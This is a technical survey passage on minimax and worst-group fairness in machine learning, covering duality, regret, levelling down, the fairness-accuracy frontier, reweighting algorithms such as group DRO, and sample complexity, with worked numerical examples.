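In general, min and max can be swapped if the family of classifiers is convex and every group's risk is a convex function of the classifier. A family is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. A risk is convex if an average of two classifiers has a risk no higher than the average of their risks. Randomised classifiers meet both conditions under the zero-one loss. In *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022) write the loss of a randomised classifier as one minus the probability it gives to the correct label. This loss is linear in the classifier, so averaging two classifiers averages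 their risks exactly.

Randomisation is unnecessary if the classifier outputs a probability and the loss is convex in that probability, as cross-entropy and squared error are. Suppose the three-value classifier outputs a probability q for middle cases and its loss is squared error. The risks are then 0.118 + 0.4(q − 0.2)² in A and 0.09 + 0.5(0.9 − q)² in B. They are equal at about q = 0.525, where both are 0.160, and the optimal weight on B is 0.41. However, solving the min-max problem for a smooth loss need not solve it for the error rate. Converting this output to a label with a cut-off of 1/2 would make every middle case positive, which brings back error rates of 0.38 in A and 0.10 in B.

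John von Neumann proved that the order of play does not matter if each player has finitely many options and may randomise, but it can matter with infinitely many options. Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and Kasaei (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Minimax Excess Risk*, point to simple games on an interval of numbers that the second player always wins. They prove that the order can be swapped in a learning problem with a bounded loss if the set of possible data distributions is compact, roughly meaning that it has no missing limit points and does not stretch out indefinitely. With a finite list of groups and bounded losses, the order can always be swapped, because the set of group weights is compact.

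With randomised predictions, two applicants with identical files could get different answers, which may be hard to defend in lending or medicine. The classifier also has to make a new random draw for each case. If a bank tossed a coin once and used the chosen rule for everybody, one group would have a high error rate from then on. An irrelevant input can replace the random draw. For example, the classifier could predict "positive" for middle cases whose application number ends in 00 to 55, which gives t = 0.56 and a worst-group risk of 0.276. Real data often have many input values, and a deterministic rule can then come close to the randomised optimum without using an irrelevant input.

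### Which groups carry weight

Suppose the min-max value and the dual value are both v. Let f* be a min-max classifier and λ* a set of optimal weights. Then

v = min over f of Σ_g λ*_g R_g(f) ≤ Σ_g λ*_g R_g(f*) ≤ max over g of R_g(f*) = v

Both ends equal v, so everything in between does too. Equality in the left half means that f* minimises the λ*-weighted risk. Equality in the right half means that a weighted average of the group risks equals the largest of them, which is possible only if every group with positive weight has the largest risk. This property is known as complementary slackness.

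Groups often tie for the highest risk. If one group were strictly worst, the designer could usually lower its risk at the others' expense until another group's risk was equally high. The exception is when the worst group already has the lowest risk any allowed classifier can give it. In the example, this is true of A under the group-aware classifier, so A gets all the weight and B, the minority, gets none. The optimal weights therefore need not favour small groups, and a small group that is easy to predict may need no extra weight.

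The weights have an older interpretation in statistical decision theory. There, a decision-maker does not know the state of the world and assigns each possible state a probability, called a prior. If the state is the group that a case comes from, λ is a prior. The Bayes-optimal classifier for that prior predicts "positive" wherever

Σ_g λ_g P(x | g)(2η_g(x) − 1) > 0

This is the group-blind rule from the last section with the population shares π_g replaced by λ_g. The dual problem is then to find the least favourable prior, the one for which the lowest achievable risk is highest. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues find the same structure in a larger game, where the designer picks a learning algorithm and an opponent picks the distribution that generates the data.

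A least favourable prior is the mix of groups that is hardest for a group-blind classifier, not an estimate of the population. In the example, no group-blind classifier can have an average error below 27.5% when B's weight is 0.375, but at every other mix some classifier does better. The min-max classifier has an error rate of 27.5% in both groups, so its average error is 27.5% whatever the mix. This protects against a change in the mix, but if B's share stays at 10%, the average error is 27.5% when 17.6% was achievable.

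Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues quote the statistician Bradley Efron's complaint that "there couldn't be a more pessimistic and defensive theory than minimax". They add that in practice the world does not study an algorithm and then choose the worst distribution for it. The swap partly answers this objection, because once the designer may randomise, an opponent who fixes the mix of groups in advance does as much damage as one who sees the classifier first. Preparing for the hardest mix is still pessimistic, but it makes more sense when nobody knows the future mix or when each group's risk matters for its own sake.

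### From the right weights to the right model

A developer who knew the optimal group weights could sometimes use them in ordinary training instead of solving the min-max problem. Sagawa and colleagues give conditions for this in their Proposition 1. Suppose the loss is continuous and convex in the model's parameters, and the sets of allowed parameters and of possible test populations are convex and compact. Then for every min-max solution there is a population, such as a mix of the groups, on which that solution has the lowest average loss.

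The proposition guarantees only that the min-max solution is one of the best models for those weights. In the example, every t gives the same weighted risk at the correct weight, λ_B = 0.375, so a training program could return t = 0 and leave B with a risk of 0.50. Nearby weights don't help, because a weight of 0.37 gives t = 0 and a risk of 0.50 for B, while 0.38 gives t = 1 and a risk of 0.10. Squared error avoids this problem because a single prediction minimises the weighted loss at each input value, and that prediction changes smoothly with the weights.

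Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, study a method that compresses data into a few dimensions, with a penalty on the extra loss of the worst-served group. Several sets of weights may be optimal, but under a condition on the reweighted data they all lead to the same compression.

Without convexity, there may be no weights for which minimising the weighted average loss gives the min-max solution. Sagawa and colleagues construct a counterexample with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The min-max solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a parameter value with a worst-case loss of 1.0. For a simpler example, suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on the two points. The third has the smallest worst-case loss. But if the first point has weight w and the second 1 − w, the first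 two models have average losses of 1 − w and w. The smaller of these is at most 0.5, while the third model's average loss is always 0.6, so no weights select the third model. Choosing between the first two models with a fair coin gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each point, which is also lower than the third model's 0.6.

Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so the proposition does not directly cover them. Martinez and colleagues argue that the theory still applies because cross-entropy is convex in the network's output and a large enough network can approximate any function, including the average of two other networks' outputs. This is reasonable for an idealised network that always reaches the best function, but a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the average, and training may not reach the best function. Sagawa and colleagues note that, under regularity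 conditions, the min-max solution is a stationary point of some weighted loss, meaning that small changes in the parameters do not improve that loss to first order. Their counterexample shows that the solution can still be far from the minimum of the weighted loss.

Even if good weights exist, they depend on the solution the developer is looking for. Finding them means solving the dual problem, which the algorithms in the next section do. Sagawa and colleagues describe common fixed weights, such as inverse group size, as heuristics.

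### Waste in the groups that are not worst

The min-max criterion depends only on the highest group risk, so a solution can give other groups a higher risk than necessary. If we add a group C to the example, with all its cases at a fourth input value that A and B never have, and "positive" is right for 90% of them, then C's risk could be as low as 0.10. But a classifier that sometimes predicts "negative" there, giving C a risk of 0.25, still solves the min-max problem, because its worst-group risk is still 0.275. The optimal weights don't rule it out, because complementary slackness gives C a weight of zero.

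Martinez and colleagues deal with this by requiring the classifier to be Pareto-efficient, meaning no other classifier in the family is at least as good for every group and better for one. Among the Pareto-efficient classifiers, they pick the one with the smallest worst-group risk. C would then get 0.10. Any classifier that minimises a weighted risk with strictly positive weights for every group is Pareto-efficient, whether or not the losses are convex. Martinez and colleagues prove that if the losses and the family are convex, suitable weights can recover every Pareto-efficient classifier.

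Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, say that min-max training always produces Pareto-efficient models. Group C shows that this is not always true. It is true if the min-max solution is unique, since any model that improved on it for one group without harming the others would also be a min-max solution. The solution is unique, for example, when every group's loss is strictly convex in all the parameters.

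Several Pareto-efficient classifiers may share the same worst-group risk. Suppose some inputs force a trade-off between C and another group D, and one classifier gives them risks of 0.10 and 0.25 while another gives both 0.20. A and B have a risk of 0.275 under either classifier. A lexicographic version of the criterion chooses between them by minimising the largest risk, then the second largest among the remaining solutions, and so on. Here it picks the second classifier. Exact ties hardly ever occur when risks are estimated from data, so a developer has to decide how close two values must be to count as equal.

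### Groups whose labels are noisy

A group that is hard to predict can receive all the weight. Suppose a third group N, alongside A and B, has labels that are coin tosses at every input value. Its risk is 0.50 whatever the classifier does, so the worst-group risk can never be below 0.50. All the weight can then go to N, and the ERM classifier is a min-max solution even though it leaves B's risk at 0.50. Adding N therefore removes B's protection without lowering N's risk.

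Agarwal and Zhang give a numerical version of the problem in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). One data source always produces 0.1. Another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The learner has to estimate both means with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

| Estimate | Risk on the constant source | Risk on the coin source | Largest risk | Largest regret |
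| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The min-max criterion selects 0.6 because its risk on the coin source is 0.03 lower, even though it is much worse on the constant source. Most of the coin source's risk is noise that no estimate can remove. An estimate's regret on a source is its risk minus the lower of the two estimates' risks on that source. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

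In the three-value example, the lowest possible risks are 0.14 for A and 0.10 for B, so the regrets are 0.24t for A and 0.40 − 0.40t for B. Both equal 0.15 at t = 0.625, where the risks are 0.29 in A and 0.25 in B. The optimal weight on B is still 0.375, because subtracting a constant from each group's risk does not change which classifier is best for given weights. If N is present, its regret is always zero, so the answer is the same.

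Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, show that a group's risk in linear regression is exactly the sum of its regret, which measures the distance between the shared coefficients and the group's own best ones, and its noise. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) uses regret for the same reason when pooling studies from several sites to estimate how well a treatment works for different people, since a few noisy sites could otherwise dominate the estimate.

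Minimising the worst group's regret can also lead to a poor choice. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models with risks of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5 + ε, 0.4) on two populations, where ε is tiny. Because the first model has zero risk on the first population, the other two have a regret of about 0.5 there. The regret criterion picks the second model because its risk on the first population is ε lower than the third's, although the third is far better on the second population. Ordinary min-max risk picks the third, which they call arguably the right choice.

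The benchmark, a group's lowest possible risk, also has to be estimated from data. A flexible model trained on one small group can fit every example in it, and its training loss then gives an estimate of zero. If this happens for every group, regret on the training data equals risk and the correction disappears. Regret can also hide bad data. If a hospital records poor patients' histories so carelessly that no classifier predicts well for them, their regret may be close to zero while their risk stays high. Reweighting would not fix that, but a criterion that uses risk at least shows which group needs better records.

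### Levelling down and equal errors

Minimising the worst group's risk can raise the risk for other groups. In the example, moving from ERM to the min-max classifier raises A's risk from 0.14 to 0.275 and lowers B's from 0.50 to 0.275. Among 10,000 people, 9,000 of them in A, this adds 1,215 errors in A and removes 225 in B. Anyone who counts each person's error equally will object to 5.4 new errors for each one avoided.

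Philosophers and lawyers have a related complaint about equality, called the levelling-down objection. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply it to methods that require equal error rates or equal decision rates across groups. These requirements don't specify how good the common rate must be, so a method can meet them by making the better-off groups worse off with no gain to the others. For example, a classifier that tosses a coin for everybody satisfies the requirement of equal error rates, with a rate of 0.50 in every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down can rarely be justified where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine.

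The min-max criterion, by contrast, gives no reason to raise B's risk to A's level in the group-aware version of the example, and its Pareto version forbids it. In the group-blind version A loses, but B gains at every step, so this is a trade-off between groups and not levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense. Martinez and colleagues prove that no classifier with equal risks is better for any group than their min-max classifier. If a law requires equal risks, they suggest starting from the min-max classifier and worsening the better-off groups' predictions until all the risks match.

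There is evidence that equalising methods level down in practice. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on CelebA with a penalty on the difference in true positive rates between men and women, and varied its strength. As the difference shrank, accuracy fell for every group, including the worst one. They attribute this to the networks' flexibility. A network that fits all its training examples has no gap on the training data for the penalty to correct, while almost any disturbance that lowers accuracy on new images can also narrow the gap. They recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst group, which levelling down cannot improve.

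The same thing happens when developers adjust the thresholds of a finished model. Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) finds that such an adjustment met its constraint but lowered performance by a similar amount in every subgroup. This is close to what the mathematics predicts. Each group has a limited set of achievable pairs of true and false positive rates. A common pair must be achievable for every group, so it can be no better than the hardest group allows.

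As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a standard that every group must reach. In the three-value example, a rule that no group's risk may exceed 0.35 gives t = 0.375, with risks of 0.23 in A and 0.35 in B. The average risk is 0.242, compared with 0.275 for the min-max classifier. The min-max value is the strictest limit that every group can meet, so a limit of 0.25 would be impossible here. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a classifier that predicts "positive" for everyone has a perfect true positive rate in every group, so a minimum on that rate alone protects nobody from false alarms.

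### One point on the fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang, Lu and Mu describe the full range of compromises between A and B in *Algorithm Design* (2021). For two groups, they call one pair of group errors better than another if neither group's error is higher, the difference between the two errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs for which no better pair is achievable. People with different values prefer different points on it. A utilitarian minimises the average error over the population, as ERM does. An egalitarian minimises the difference between the groups' errors. A Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls) minimises the larger error, which is the min-max problem.

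In the group-blind example, every t between 0 and 1 gives a point on the frontier.

| Criterion | t | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.176 |
| No group's risk above 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.242 |
| Min-max risk | 0.5625 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Min-max regret | 0.625 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.352 |

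The shape of the frontier depends on the inputs. Liang and colleagues call the inputs group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best classifier. The inputs in the example are group-balanced, since A has an error of 0.14 against B's 0.50 under A's best classifier, and B has 0.10 against A's 0.38 under B's. The frontier then runs between these two points, and one group's error rises along it as the other's falls. The Rawlsian and the egalitarian both choose the point where the errors are equal. Nobody with preferences of this kind would accept a change that raised both errors.

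If one group has the lower error under both classifiers, the inputs are group-skewed. In Liang and colleagues' example, a yes-or-no score predicts the label with an error of 1/4 in one group and 1/3 in the other, and the same rule is best for both. The min-max solution uses the score. The frontier continues from there to the point where both errors are 1/2. Closing the gap completely requires a classifier that is no better than a coin toss for either group, which an egalitarian would still choose.

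Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects showed such a preference, choosing a more equal division of money even though another division gave everyone more. Most people in such experiments do not choose this way, and a preference about dividing money may not carry over to medical diagnoses. The frontier alone does not determine which view is right.

If the classifier has the group label, the frontier is a straight segment on which the worse-off group always has its lowest possible error. In the example, the segment runs from (0.14, 0.10) to (0.14, 0.14). Every point on it solves the min-max problem, so the min-max criterion alone allows B's error to be raised without any benefit to A. Adding the Pareto requirement rules this out and leaves only (0.14, 0.10).

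Developers can move along the efficient part of the frontier by changing the group weights, but adding a penalty for unfairness may take them off it. Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regression models to predict employment on three samples of survey data, with men and women as the groups, and gradually increased a fairness penalty. In all three samples, the penalised models had higher group losses than efficient models would have had. Their own method searches for the group weights that minimise a fairness measure supplied by the user, so the result stays efficient. It can produce the min-max solution, but a different fairness measure would often lead to different weights.

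A small move away from ERM may raise the average loss very little. For their compression method, Xu and colleagues prove that, except in some degenerate cases, a small penalty on the worst group's regret reduces that regret in proportion to the penalty, while the average loss rises only in proportion to the penalty's square. The result relies on the average loss being flat near its minimum. It is not flat under the zero-one loss in the three-value example, where each one-point reduction in B's risk, including the first, adds 0.44 points to the average.

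All of this assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* studies two groups that share a linear model estimated from limited data. The designer chooses a weight for each group to target a point on the frontier, but the estimated model misses that point. Even if the weighted loss rises only slightly, one group's error can go up while the other's goes down, as if the designer had chosen different weights. The paper bounds the distance between the intended and achieved errors for all weights at once. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so the smallest group tends to limit how precisely a designer can choose a point on the frontier. Halving that group's contribution to the bound takes four times as many examples from it.

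## Algorithms that find the group weights, and how much data they need

The three-value example has only one free weight, so a short table was enough to find its best value. With twenty groups and a classifier that takes hours to train, nobody can try every combination of weights. The usual algorithms repeat the game between designer and opponent over many rounds. In each round, a learner picks a classifier, and a weight-setter then shifts weight towards the groups with the highest risk.

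The standard rule for the weight-setter is exponential weights. It multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηR_g), where R_g is the group's risk in the round just played and η is a step size, then divides the weights by their total so that they sum to one. If there are k groups, the losses lie between 0 and 1, and η suits the number of rounds T, the average weighted risk over the T rounds is at most √(ln k / (2T)) below what the best fixed weights would have given.

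This solves the min-max problem if the learner always answers with the best classifier for the current weights. Let v be the min-max value. The learner's weighted risk never exceeds v, because the smallest weighted risk is at most v for any weights. The best fixed weights in hindsight put all their weight on the group with the highest average risk over the rounds, so that group's average risk is at most v + √(ln k / 2T). A classifier that predicts each new case with one of the T classifiers, picked at random, has group risks equal to the averages over the rounds, so its worst-group risk is within √(ln k / 2T) of the best possible.

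### Retraining in every round

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, turn this argument into an algorithm, MinimaxFair. It starts with each group's weight equal to its share of the data, so the first round is ERM. Each round then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the data with the current group weights.
2. Measure its risk on each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of η times that risk, and rescale.

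The output is the random mix of all the rounds' classifiers.

In the three-value example, the best response is t = 0 when B's weight is below 0.375 and t = 1 when it is above. With η = 1, B's weight starts at 0.10 and climbs to 0.32 by round 5, and the learner chooses t = 0 each time. In round 6 the weight reaches 0.40 and the learner switches to t = 1. B's risk is now lower than A's, so B's weight drops to 0.34 and the learner switches back to t = 0. The learner keeps switching in later rounds, but the average settles.

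| Rounds played | Rounds with t = 1 | Average t | Risk in A | Risk in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.212 | 0.380 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.54 | 0.270 | 0.284 |
| 1,000 | 560 | 0.56 | 0.274 | 0.276 |
| Min-max solution | | 0.5625 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

A round with t = 0 raises the logarithm of the ratio of B's weight to A's by 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36, and a round with t = 1 lowers it by 0.38 − 0.10 = 0.28. The ratio can stay near its threshold only if a fraction 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625 of the rounds have t = 1, so the average approaches 0.5625. No single round's classifier does as well as the average, because none of them randomises.

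Diana and colleagues' theorem guarantees a result within ε of the optimum after ln k/(2ε²) rounds. For two groups and an accuracy of one percentage point, that is 3,466 complete training runs. The count assumes equal starting weights. Starting from population shares can take longer if a group is small, as the first five rounds of the example show. But the count is a worst-case figure, and the example is within 0.2 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. A developer can also check progress, because every round gives a lower bound on v. In round 11 of the example, B's weight is 0.3735 and the bound is already 0.274.

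The guarantee requires a trainer that exactly minimises any weighted loss. Weighted least squares does this for linear regression, but nobody has an efficient method for exactly minimising the error rate. For classification, Diana and colleagues use heuristics instead, so the theorem no longer applies.

They also have a version for developers who would accept a higher worst-group risk in exchange for a lower average risk. The developer sets a cap on every group's risk, like the limit of 0.35 in the last section, and the algorithm adds weight to groups above the cap and removes weight from groups below it. The theorem for this version is much weaker. For two groups, it guarantees an accuracy of one point only after about 250 billion rounds.

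### One gradient step per round

Nobody retrains a large neural network thousands of times. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces each training run with one gradient step. It keeps a weight for every group and repeats the following:

1. Draw a group at random, with equal probabilities, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the loss on the example.
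3. Rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the step size for the weights is 0.1, and the model has a loss of 2 on an example from B. B's weight becomes 0.1 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.122, or 0.119 after rescaling, and the method multiplies the example's gradient by this new weight. If B's losses stay high, its weight keeps growing and its examples change the model more. In practice the method uses small batches of examples and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

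For convex losses, the average of the parameters over all T steps has an expected worst-group risk within

2k √(10(D²G² + C² ln k) / T)

of the best possible. Here D bounds the size of the parameter vector, G the size of the gradients and C the loss. Four times as many steps halve the bound, and doubling the number of groups takes more than four times as many steps to keep it the same. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the theorem does not cover the models that group DRO was designed for, and the case for using it there rests on experiments.

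*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that stores no group weights. At each step it measures every group's risk on a comparison set, draws a new example from the group that currently has the highest risk, and takes an ordinary gradient step on it. The fraction of steps that a group receives serves as its weight. For convex losses this also converges at a rate of 1/√T, apart from the error in measuring the group risks. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of group DRO, which also picked the worst group at each step, was unstable in some of their experiments. This is compatible with the convergence result, which applies to the average of the parameters under a convex loss, a setting those experiments did not test.

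A second algorithm by Abernethy and colleagues uses exponential weights with a gradient step that corrects for the previous gradient, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T steps. With two groups, and if the constants in each bound multiply to one, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps with the simple method and 167 with the faster one. However, each step of the faster method uses the whole dataset, while each step of the simple method trains on one example.

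Abernethy and colleagues suggest that, when one very hard group would otherwise get all the weight, each group's data can be replaced with a blend of that group and the whole population. This helps the other groups on average, but it would not lower B's risk in the last section's example with the coin-toss group N. N's blended risk is always the highest, and the classifier can change only the population-average part of it. Minimising the highest blended risk is therefore the same as ERM, which leaves B's risk at 0.50.

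### The average and the last model

These guarantees are for averages, but most people who train neural networks keep the last model, or the one that did best on validation data. The difference matters even in simple games. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, recall that when both players take plain gradient steps, they can circle the solution or spiral away from it. For example, if one player minimises xy over x while the other maximises it over y, the solution is x = y = 0, and with simultaneous steps of size 0.1 the distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step.

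Extragradient methods fix this by having each player take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and then use that gradient to move from the original position. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan prove that the last iterate of their version converges slightly faster than 1/√T, and the user does not need to know how quickly the gradients can change. They report strong results on min-max group fairness, among other problems. The proof requires the loss to be convex in the learner's parameters, so it does not extend to neural networks. For convex problems, the method removes the need to average the iterates. Averaging can destroy useful structure, such as having many parameters equal to zero.

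### Drawing more examples from the worst group

Raising a group's weight makes its examples count more but adds no information about the group. The simple method of Abernethy and colleagues still minimises the worst group's training risk at the same rate when it draws from a fixed dataset, but the gap between training and test risk then depends on the group with the fewest examples.

A developer who can collect new data can decide which group to sample next. This saves data when the developer doesn't know beforehand which groups are hard. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives a construction in which examples from one group provide no information about any other. For example, one of 100 groups might need about 1,000 examples, ten might need 100 each and the other 89 might need 10 each, but nobody knows which groups are which.

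- With one round of collection, the developer has to draw 1,000 examples from every group, or 100,000 in total.
- With two rounds, the developer can draw 100 from each group, which is enough for all but one, and then 1,000 from that one. The total is 11,000.
- With three rounds, the developer draws 10 from each group, then 100 from each of the 11 that are still unsolved, and finally 1,000 from the last. The total is 3,100.

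When some classifier in the family is right on every group, about log k rounds of data collection are provably enough to reach the smallest possible sample. If no classifier is perfect, about √k rounds suffice. The number of rounds matters in practice because each one may mean another survey or another batch of labelling.

*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) also builds the training set step by step, but uses a different rule to choose the next group. It reports results comparable to those of Abernethy and colleagues' method when both are well tuned.

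### How many examples k groups need

The standard measure of a classifier family's flexibility is its VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Rules that label an input positive when one measurement is above a cut-off have d = 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Linear classifiers with ten features and a constant have d = 11. For a single population, about d/ε² examples are enough to find a classifier whose risk is within ε of the lowest in the family. This figure and those below leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

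With k groups and a fixed sample from each, learning takes about dk/ε² examples in total, the same as learning each group separately. Playing the game should need fewer examples, since one classifier serves all the groups, but a naive version doesn't. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, counts about (d + k)/ε² examples per round and 1/ε² rounds, for a total of (d + k)/ε⁴ if every round uses new data.

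| Method | Examples needed | With d = 100, k = 20, ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed sample from every group | dk/ε² | 800,000 |
| Game with new data in each round | (d + k)/ε⁴ | 19,200,000 |
| Game that reuses data | (d + k)/ε² | 48,000 |

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reached the figure in the last row, which matches a known lower bound. Their algorithm keeps the examples from earlier rounds and draws more from a group only when its weight rises well above its previous peak. The number of examples a group needs is therefore roughly proportional to its peak weight. The main step of the proof shows that the peak weights of all k groups add up to no more than a logarithmic factor. If every group's weight peaked at one, the sum would be k and there would be no saving.

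Peng found a nearly matching result at the same time with a different method. The number of rounds depends on how widely the losses differ between groups, so the algorithm first discards classifiers that do badly on large parts of the mixture. This narrows the spread, so fewer rounds are needed. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the computing time of Peng's algorithm grows exponentially, even with a trainer that finds exact minima, while their own algorithm needs only ordinary calls to such a trainer.

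The saving from adaptive sampling depends on randomised predictions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any algorithm that must return one deterministic classifier from the family needs about dk/ε² examples on some problems. A bank or hospital that cannot use randomised predictions may therefore lose this saving, in addition to any gap in worst-group risk between deterministic and randomised classifiers. The lower bound is for the hardest problems, and many real ones may need fewer examples.

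### Label noise and the cost of checking

The 1/ε² rate comes from allowing any pattern of noise in the labels. If some classifier is always right, a single population needs only about d/ε examples and k groups need about (d + k)/ε. Bounded label noise falls between these cases. One classifier is best for every group, and the recorded label disagrees with it at most, say, a quarter of the time at any input. A single population still needs only about d/ε examples in this case.

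Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) show in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that this speed does not carry over to k groups. Their algorithm trains a classifier on an equal mixture of the groups, tests it on each group, sets aside the groups that pass and trains again on the rest. If the average excess error over the mixture is at most ε, no more than half of its groups can have an excess error of 2ε or more, so 100 groups take about seven rounds. Groups set aside in different rounds may end up with different classifiers.

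The testing is the expensive part. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε takes about 1/ε² examples. The alternative is to learn the group separately, which takes d/ε. With noise of 25%, every method needs at least about

d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε)

examples. For d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 1.1 million, ten times what (d + k)/ε would suggest but still far below the 10 million for learning each group separately. With d = 50 the testing costs more than it saves, and separate learning is the better choice.

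In this setting, the same classifier is best for every group. The extra data is needed only to find out which groups already have a good classifier. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that about k√d/ε further samples are unavoidable if the goal is to match each group's own lowest error and the developer doesn't know those errors.

### Many overlapping groups and an ordinary trainer

So far the groups have been few enough to list. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers a family of groups that may be infinite and may overlap, such as every group of patients that a small decision tree can pick out from their records. The goal is low regret on all the groups at once, not the smallest worst-group risk. This is possible because the inputs determine who belongs to which group, and the predictor can combine several classifiers.

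The algorithm makes a polynomial number of calls to a weighted trainer and needs about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and the classifiers. No method can improve on this sample size, even with unlimited computing power. But ε bounds a group's regret multiplied by its share of the population. To get a regret of ε within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, the algorithm needs about 100 times as many examples.

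The trainer in this result has to search over groups and classifiers jointly, and Okoroafor proves that separate trainers for groups and classifiers cannot replace it in general unless P = NP. An ordinary classifier trainer is enough if each person belongs to at most k groups that the developer can list. The sample size then grows with log k. If there are ten recorded attributes and a group for every combination of values of any subset of them, each person belongs to 1,024 groups, but log k is only about 7.

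### Training without group labels

Sometimes nobody recorded the groups, or the developer doesn't know which ones will matter. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulation to show why hidden groups matter. Two groups of users start with equal numbers, and users leave in proportion to the error rate they experience, while the developer keeps retraining with ERM. Small random differences grow, and after 500 rounds the data contain almost no examples from one group.

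Without group labels, a developer can still protect every subgroup above a chosen size. The conditional value at risk at level α is the average loss over the worst-off fraction α of the population. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes it as the largest risk of any subpopulation of that size, so no group with a share of at least α can have a higher risk. Hashimoto and colleagues use a similar bound, the highest risk over all populations within a certain distance of the training data. For a group with a 10% share, they set the squared distance to 81, but 9 is enough, because no case can be more than ten times as common in the group as in the whole population. The smaller value gives a less pessimistic bound.

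Guarding against every subgroup is much more demanding than guarding against A and B. In the three-value example, the ERM classifier is wrong on 17.6% of people, so there is a subgroup of 10% on which it is always wrong. The same is true of any deterministic classifier with an error rate of at least 10%. Under the zero-one loss, a deterministic classifier's conditional value at risk is its average error divided by α, capped at one, so ERM already minimises it. The method can differ from ERM only with a loss such as cross-entropy.

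Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021) prove in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* that protecting any number of unknown groups above a given size is equivalent to a problem with two groups, the worst-off and everyone else. They also find a critical size, which for two labels is twice the lowest achievable average error. If the developer asks to protect subgroups smaller than that, the best classifier gives both labels a probability of 50% for everybody.

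This is because an opponent can build a subgroup by taking, at each input, all the cases with the rarer label and an equal number with the other label. Within this subgroup, the inputs don't help predict the label, so no classifier can beat random guessing. In the example, the subgroup makes up 35% of the population, while B makes up only 10%.

| Training objective | Cross-entropy in A | Cross-entropy in B |
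| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Min-max over A and B, with group labels | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Min-max over every subgroup of at least 10% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Training without group labels lowers B's loss a little compared with ERM, but makes the classifier useless. Martinez and colleagues give an advance bound on the extra worst-group risk from not knowing the groups. It is at most the hidden-group min-max value minus the lowest average risk. Here the bound is 0.26 and the actual extra risk is 0.21. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) argues that the critical size and the bound also apply to conditional value at risk, by deriving one objective from the other.

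The Blind Pareto Fairness algorithm uses the same repeated game, with weights on individual examples instead of groups. The developer chooses the minimum size of the subgroups to protect, and every example keeps at least a small weight so that people outside the worst-off subgroup also get the best predictions available to them. Choosing a size above the critical one avoids the trivial answer but leaves a group as small as B without a guarantee.

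## Reweighting imbalanced data: what the weights change

Most developers who worry about a small group or a rare class count the examples in each group, compute fixed weights from the counts and train once, rather than running a game between a learner and a weight-setter. The weights change which classifier the training aims for, but they also distort the model's probabilities and make the fit noisier. These effects are easiest to see with class imbalance, where the groups are the classes.

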